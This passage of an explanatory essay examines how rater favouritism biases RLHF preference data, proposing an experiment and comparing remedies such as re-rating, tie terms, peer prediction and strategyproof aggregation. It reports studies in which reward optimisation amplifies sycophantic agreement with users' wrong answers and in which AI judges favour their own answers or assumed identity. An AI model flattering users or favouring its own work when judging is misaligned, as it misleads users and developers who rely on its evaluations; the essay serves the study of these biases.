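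Their second result traces the difference in scores to the raters. Only comparisons between a response that has the feature and one that lacks it can create a gap between the two groups, for the same reason that a tie to both responses cancels. The gap depends on the average log-odds in those comparisons, not on which side wins more often. A few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject the familiar model's answer, perhaps because it contains an obvious error, can outweigh many in which they slightly favour it.

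The team tested the theory on questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the team selected the highest-scoring of several responses, agreement became more common on those questions as the number of responses grew, and less common on the rest.

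This supports the claim that optimisation strengthens whatever preference the reward model already has, good or bad. It does not show where the preference came from, and some reward models may have been unable to identify the right answer. The theory also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks, so the percentages in the example above illustrate the mechanism and do not predict results for any actual model.

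Raters' own preferences are a likely source of at least some sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this is partly because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because the user's beliefs and the rater's are then the same.

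If it is correct, who wrote the prompt matters more than the cancellation in the formula implies, because a belief expressed in the prompt favours only the response that agrees with it.

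## How can the bias be tested for and removed?

A direct test would randomly vary raters' ties to the same AI outputs, then train a separate reward model on each group's judgments. The outputs should come from two models of similar quality but noticeably different styles. If the two models' answers looked alike, a reward model couldn't learn the raters' bias towards one of them from the text.

The researchers would set a series of tasks, such as explaining the rules of an obscure card game, and randomly place each participant in one of four groups:

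- The no-tie group has no connection with either model.
- The assignment group learns that X is "your assistant".
- The prior-contact group talks to X every weekday for four weeks before judging anything.
- The authorship group writes the prompts that X answers.

Y answers prompts that people outside the experiment wrote for the same tasks. One person in each group then compares each pair of answers, so all four groups judge the same outputs. The no-tie group shows how often people prefer X's answers on their merits, and any extra preference for X in another group comes from the tie or from chance.

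Authors would get one attempt at each prompt, because if they could pick the best of several answers, they would get one that suited their taste even if they were unbiased. Everyone would judge the answers against the written task, so authors would gain little from knowing what they had meant. The other three groups would spend the four weeks talking to a third model, since regular use seems to make people warmer towards chatbots in general.

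### Assigning a model without naming it

Participants don't need to know which company's model they are judging. In each comparison, everyone could see one model's answer on a blue background and the other's on green, with the colours kept the same throughout. People in the assignment group would first watch a random draw give them one of the assistants, say blue, and its answers would then be labelled "your assistant". The other groups would see only the colours. People should see the draw because they might otherwise take the assignment as a hint about quality.

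Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a similar method on AI models. They labelled some items "your own selection" and others "another language model", without naming any model. They put each label on both kinds of item to separate the label's effect from the item's. The human experiment could add a few pairs labelled this way, with "your assistant" on Y's answer, and exclude them from the reward model's training data.

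### Ratings, choices and sample size

Half of each group would rate both answers from 1 to 7 with nothing at stake. The other half would choose between them, knowing that one of their choices, drawn at random, would count. For that task, they would take a paid quiz on the card game with only the chosen explanation in front of them, so choosing the more useful one would be their best strategy. (A Becker-DeGroot-Marschak bid could also measure how much more they valued it.)

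The two halves would differ in format as well as stakes, so a smaller bias among the choosers might only mean that choosing is less sensitive to the bias than rating is. Adding a group that makes unpaid choices would settle this.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.842)^2}{d^2}$$

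people in each. For the meta-analysis's average effect of 0.57, that is about 49 per group. For an effect of 0.2 it is about 393. With four kinds of tie and two kinds of judgment there are eight groups, so the totals are 392 and 3,144 people.

The larger number is safer because published studies probably overstate the effect and a label on a screen is a weak form of ownership. Even the larger number is too small to show reliably that stakes make a difference. If an effect of 0.2 vanished completely when money was involved, detecting the change would take about 785 people per group. These figures are somewhat higher than necessary, though, because each person would judge many pairs, which averages out some of the noise.

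If each of the 786 people in a tie group judged 20 pairs, that group's reward model would train on 15,720 comparisons. InstructGPT's ranking stage had about twice that many prompts, with several comparisons for each, so this dataset would be small but probably workable. The researchers would then use all four reward models to score new answers from X and Y that no participant had seen. If the model trained on the assignment group's judgments gave X a bigger lead than the no-tie model did, the bias would have passed from the labels into the reward model. The researchers should train each model several times on different samples of raters, because two reward models can differ by chance.

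Giving every tie to X makes this close to a worst case. Real preference data may contain some loyalty to each of several models.

### Which remedy suits which tie?

A developer who found such a bias would have several ways to reduce it, but most suit only some ties.

| Remedy | Assignment | Prior contact | Authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide names and labels | Removes the tie | Fails if raters recognise the style | Little use, since people know their own work |
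| Have people without a tie judge again | Works | Works, if such people can be found | Works, but strangers may misread the prompt |
| Balance ties between responses | Works well | Possible by recruiting equal numbers of each model's users | Hard, since the edited answer is always the editor's |
| Estimate a tie term for each rater | Works if assignment is random | May remove real differences in taste | May remove the author's better knowledge |

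Hiding the model's name from raters is easy, and most developers should do it anyway, but raters may still recognise a model by its style. A developer could have another model rewrite both answers in neutral prose, but classifiers can still identify which chatbot wrote an answer after rewriting, and it would remove differences in tone that users care about.

Re-rating is the most general remedy and the most expensive, but a developer can start with a sample. Suppose raters with a tie choose X's answers 55% of the time and other people choose them 50% of the time. About 1,600 comparisons from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference, and 1,600 is around 5% of the number of prompts in InstructGPT's ranking stage. For edited answers, Meta assumes that the edit always wins, and re-rating would replace that assumption with an actual comparison.

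When raters who wrote a prompt judge the answers differently from strangers, they may be biased or may simply know more about what they wanted. Researchers can help separate the two by asking the prompt writers to describe what they want in a sentence before they see any answer, then showing that sentence to the strangers. Any remaining gap is more likely to be favouritism.

Balancing raters' ties to the answers spreads the bias evenly but doesn't remove it. The better answer therefore loses much less of its lead than it would if the ties were uneven. Balancing is easy with randomly assigned labels, but for prior contact it depends on finding enough people who use the less popular model.

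The last remedy uses the tie term $b$ from the extended Bradley-Terry model. The developer records each rater's ties, estimates $b$ along with the scores, then keeps only the scores. Some raters without the tie must judge the same kinds of answer, because otherwise the model can't separate the effect of the tie from the quality of the answers.

Estimating a separate $b$ for every rater also takes a lot of data. With 40 comparisons between nearly equal answers, the standard error on one rater's $b$ would be about 0.32, as large as a plausible bias, even if the scores were known exactly. It is better to estimate the average $b$ and let a rater's estimate differ from it only when that rater's data are strong.

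### Checks and bonuses

Developers could also try to pay raters for unbiased work. A common check is to mix in questions with known answers, sometimes called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises using a few tens, or up to a hundred, in the same format as the other questions and with as little ambiguity as possible.

Golden questions have clear right answers, so they are good at catching carelessness but poor at catching favouritism, which mostly affects close calls. On 50 golden questions where the better answer leads by 3 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, an attentive rater with no tie to either answer would get about 48 right, and a rater who guessed on half the questions would get about 36. A rater with a tie of strength 0.8, which favours the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, would get about 47, so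 no sensible pass mark would separate this rater from the one with no tie.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that checking annotators against experts also works badly for preferences, because two careful people can legitimately disagree. They propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, but favouritism can make people more consistent. If raters see the same two equally good answers twice and decide afresh each time, a rater with no tie to either answer repeats their choice 50% of the time. A rater with a tie of 0.8 (in log-odds) to one answer chooses it 69% of the time, and so repeats their choice 57% of the time.

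Their analysis of bonuses is more useful, at least for carelessness. They compare a threshold bonus, paid to annotators who pass a set standard, with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Both fall short of what a company could achieve if it observed quality directly. Halving that shortfall requires checking twice as many answers with proportional pay, and nearly four times as many with a threshold bonus. But in their model, an annotator either judges carefully and follows the population's preferences or flips a coin. The model doesn't cover a diligent annotator who favours "their" assistant.

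### Peer prediction

Some payment schemes need no right answers at all. Peer prediction scores raters by how their reports relate to other people's, and Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe several versions. The simplest pays for agreement, which tempts people to give whatever answer is most common. A version called correlated agreement removes this temptation. For two raters, Alice and Bob, and questions with two possible answers, it works like this:

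1. Alice and Bob separately judge the same set of pairs.
2. The company picks one pair at random as the bonus question. Alice gains a point if her answer matches Bob's.
3. It picks a different pair as the penalty question. Alice loses a point if her answer to the bonus question matches Bob's answer to the penalty question.
4. The company repeats this with other pairs and pays Alice according to her average score.

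If Alice answers "left" every time, she matches Bob as often on the penalty question as on the bonus question, so her average score is zero. She can score higher only if her answers depend on something about each pair that Bob also noticed. If Bob reports honestly and the company knows how raters' answers are usually related, Alice can't raise her expected score by misreporting what she thinks.

What Bob noticed need not be quality. Suppose that X's answer is better in half the pairs and appears on the left in half of them. Raters with no tie pick the better answer 80% of the time. Raters with a tie to X pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is X's and 64% of the time when it is Y's. Alice's average score then depends on whom the company compares her with:

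| | Bob has no tie | Bob has a tie to X |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice has no tie** | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| **Alice has a tie to X** | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Alice's favouritism costs her money if Bob doesn't share it, but if he does, it earns her money that she would lose by being unbiased. A company that kept its highest-scoring annotators would gradually end up with annotators who share the most common bias. This is a serious drawback when nearly everyone uses the same few chatbots.

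These scores assume that Alice and Bob report "left" or "right". If the company converted their reports to "X" or "Y" before scoring, a steady lean towards X would make them match more often on the penalty question too. Alice would then earn about 0.16 without a tie and 0.15 with one, even if Bob favoured X. The conversion would discourage general loyalty to X, but not a shared bias that varies between pairs, such as a liking for the one-line summaries at the top of some of X's answers.

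Zhang and colleagues raise a separate problem with how companies turn scores into pay. The usual guarantee for honest raters covers only their average score, so it can fail if companies pay a bonus only above some threshold. Dishonesty might lower a rater's average but raise their chance of a very high score. The team therefore looks for schemes in which honesty gives at least as good a chance as dishonesty of reaching any given score, and finds that none of three widely studied schemes does this without strong assumptions. Its own scheme, for questions with two answers, sets how often each answer should appear and randomly flips the excess answers before scoring.

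As with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, paying Alice to be honest can't undo a real change in what she thinks. If Bob is unbiased, she could earn more only by noticing her own favouritism and correcting for it, which people seem to find difficult.

### When raters want to influence the model

Other schemes deal with raters who deliberately misreport their preferences because they care how the finished model behaves. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed an AI system would learn from them. Someone fond of an assistant might likewise choose its responses to keep its behaviour from changing.

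*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single strategic rater can do great damage in the worst case. In the paper's example, one rater disagrees with all the others and pulls the trained model away from what they want by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up giving them, on average, only $1/k$ of the benefit that the best model would. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. With ten raters, for example, a method that always follows one of them could benefit only that rater.

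Their compromise, which needs no payments, fits a separate reward function to each rater's choices and takes the median of the results. It allows for uncertainty by optimising for the worst plausible case. Under further assumptions about the data and the available models, raters have little to gain by lying, and the resulting model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

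The median also helps against sincere favouritism, as long as only a minority of raters share it. Suppose five of 11 raters add 0.8 to the score of X's familiar style and the other six add nothing. The mean bonus is 0.36, but the median is zero. If one of the six also came to favour X, the median would rise to 0.8 and the mean only to 0.44. Fitting a separate function to each rater also takes far more data per person than many annotation projects collect.

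Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use charges instead. Raters report how strongly they favour each answer, and the scheme sets each rater's charge so that they gain nothing by exaggerating. Like peer prediction, this elicits honest opinions, including those biased by a rater's tie to an answer.

### Giving biased comparisons less weight

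A developer could instead accept biased labels and try to learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have an AI judge estimate the probability $D$ that a rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then multiplies the difference in scores for that comparison by

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which $w$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a choice with a 20% chance of being biased gets a weight of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The reward model treats the second choice as little better than a coin toss, so it hardly affects the scores.

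The team tested this on questions designed to trigger errors such as anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first information received. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before this training. Training on the simulated raters' labels with fixed or random weights lowered that to about 1.7%, while training with the new weights raised it to 67.6%.

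These results depend on the judge recognising the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four kinds that it identified less than 55% of the time, accuracy was at most one point higher.

Ownership bias would probably be among the failures. A judge can spot anchoring by reading the question and the chosen answer, but nothing in the text shows that the rater has used X every day for a year, so the developer would have to record that separately. Estimating a tie term from those records would usually be better, because it corrects the direction of the bias and keeps what those raters know about quality.

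### Looking for shifts that raters share

Records of raters' working conditions would help test a related hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose a plan for testing this but report no measurements of preference raters, and their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators.

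Its arithmetic applies to any bias that many raters share. If 20% of labels come from people whose preferences have shifted by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fitted this exactly would score the favoured answer about 0.12 higher. Under the idealised training described earlier, with $\beta$ at 10, that lead would more than triple the favoured answer's frequency relative to the other answer.

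Collecting more labels from the same workforce doesn't remove such a shift, and can give false confidence about it. In another of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group are slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical). Together they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

The audit plan checks whether preferences drift as annotators spend longer on the work, or change suddenly when their conditions do. A developer could adapt it to test for the effects of prior contact with little extra work. If annotators become attached to the models they judge, their preference for the current model family over an outside rival should grow over a six-week contract, and new annotators judging the same pairs should not show this increase. The test requires timestamps, rater identifiers and a history of which models each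 person has seen. Public datasets often include timestamps but seldom include that history.

### Changing the question

It may also be possible to change how people turn their feelings into a judgment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge by whichever standard the learning algorithm assumed. In a simple driving game, people compared short clips of a vehicle collecting coins and heading for a goal. They could compare the clips by the points scored in each or by how close the driver came to making the best decisions.

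Showing people the relevant numbers and training them in the standard both worked well. Rewording the question also helped, though the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, people trained in one of the standards did not follow it on a new task, perhaps because learning and then transferring it was too tiring.

Nobody in these experiments had a connection to a clip, and judging a driving game is quite different from judging an essay. The rewording is the easiest idea to borrow. In Shu's experiment, mug owners and non-owners gave almost identical ratings of how much a stranger would like the mug. Asking annotators "Which answer would most users find more helpful?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" might therefore reduce favouritism, and the proposed experiment could test this by randomly varying the wording.

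### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Replacing human raters with AI judges avoids favouritism towards an assistant the rater has used for months, but AI judges can still favour answers labelled as their own or written in their own style.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on the first of these. One made use of the fact that GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself when accessed through OpenAI's API. The researchers gave it a list of good and bad words and asked it to put either "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. Without being told which model it was, it favoured GPT on 53% of the words, close to chance. This rose to 94% when they told it that it was ChatGPT and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini.

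Word association differs greatly from judging answers, but milder effects also appeared in realistic decisions. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a security product 5.74 out of 7 if the product ran on GPT and 5.62 if it ran on Gemini. When it was told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Across all such tests, the two models studied, both now old, favoured the option that matched the identity they were given 65.6% of the time. Instructing them to be "neutral and unbiased" made almost no difference, as they still did so 64.9% of the time in the repeated tests.

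Chae and colleagues found a label effect in ten newer models, without naming any of them. Each model picked 20 story elements from a list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, the selections carried no traces of a model's writing style. The label "your own selection" raised average scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the label "another language model", and the effect was just as large when the label was false.

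A false label of this kind is a form of assignment, so the experiment is the closest text equivalent of Beggan's drink insulator experiment, with AI judges in place of people. For six of the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them. The team repeated the test with research proposals and found a smaller rise of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, although proposals labelled as the judge's own scored slightly lower for feasibility.

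Chae and colleagues found no clear sign that judges favoured their own selections when the labels were removed. This result adjusts for the quality of the selections and excludes two judges that used only two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. It might suggest hiding the source removes the bias.

Hiding who wrote an answer doesn't remove the bias for ordinary text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions. For comparison, doubling an answer's length improved its rank by about 1.3 positions.

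Revealing the models' names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The judges were evidently responding to something in the answers, such as style, the choice of evidence or ideas about what makes a good answer. Chae and colleagues' story elements contained far fewer of these clues, which probably explains why the bias disappeared there. Doctors have not finished reviewing the medical answers, so it isn't yet clear how often the judges were wrong to prefer their own work.

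Removing labels and choosing judges from a different family than the models they compare should reduce this bias in preference data. Judges in Ansari and colleagues' study ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did, although that average includes each judge's own answers. A mixed panel helps for the same reason that balanced ties do. But if an outside judge was trained to predict the choices of people who already favoured X, it could reproduce their preference without having any tie to X itself.
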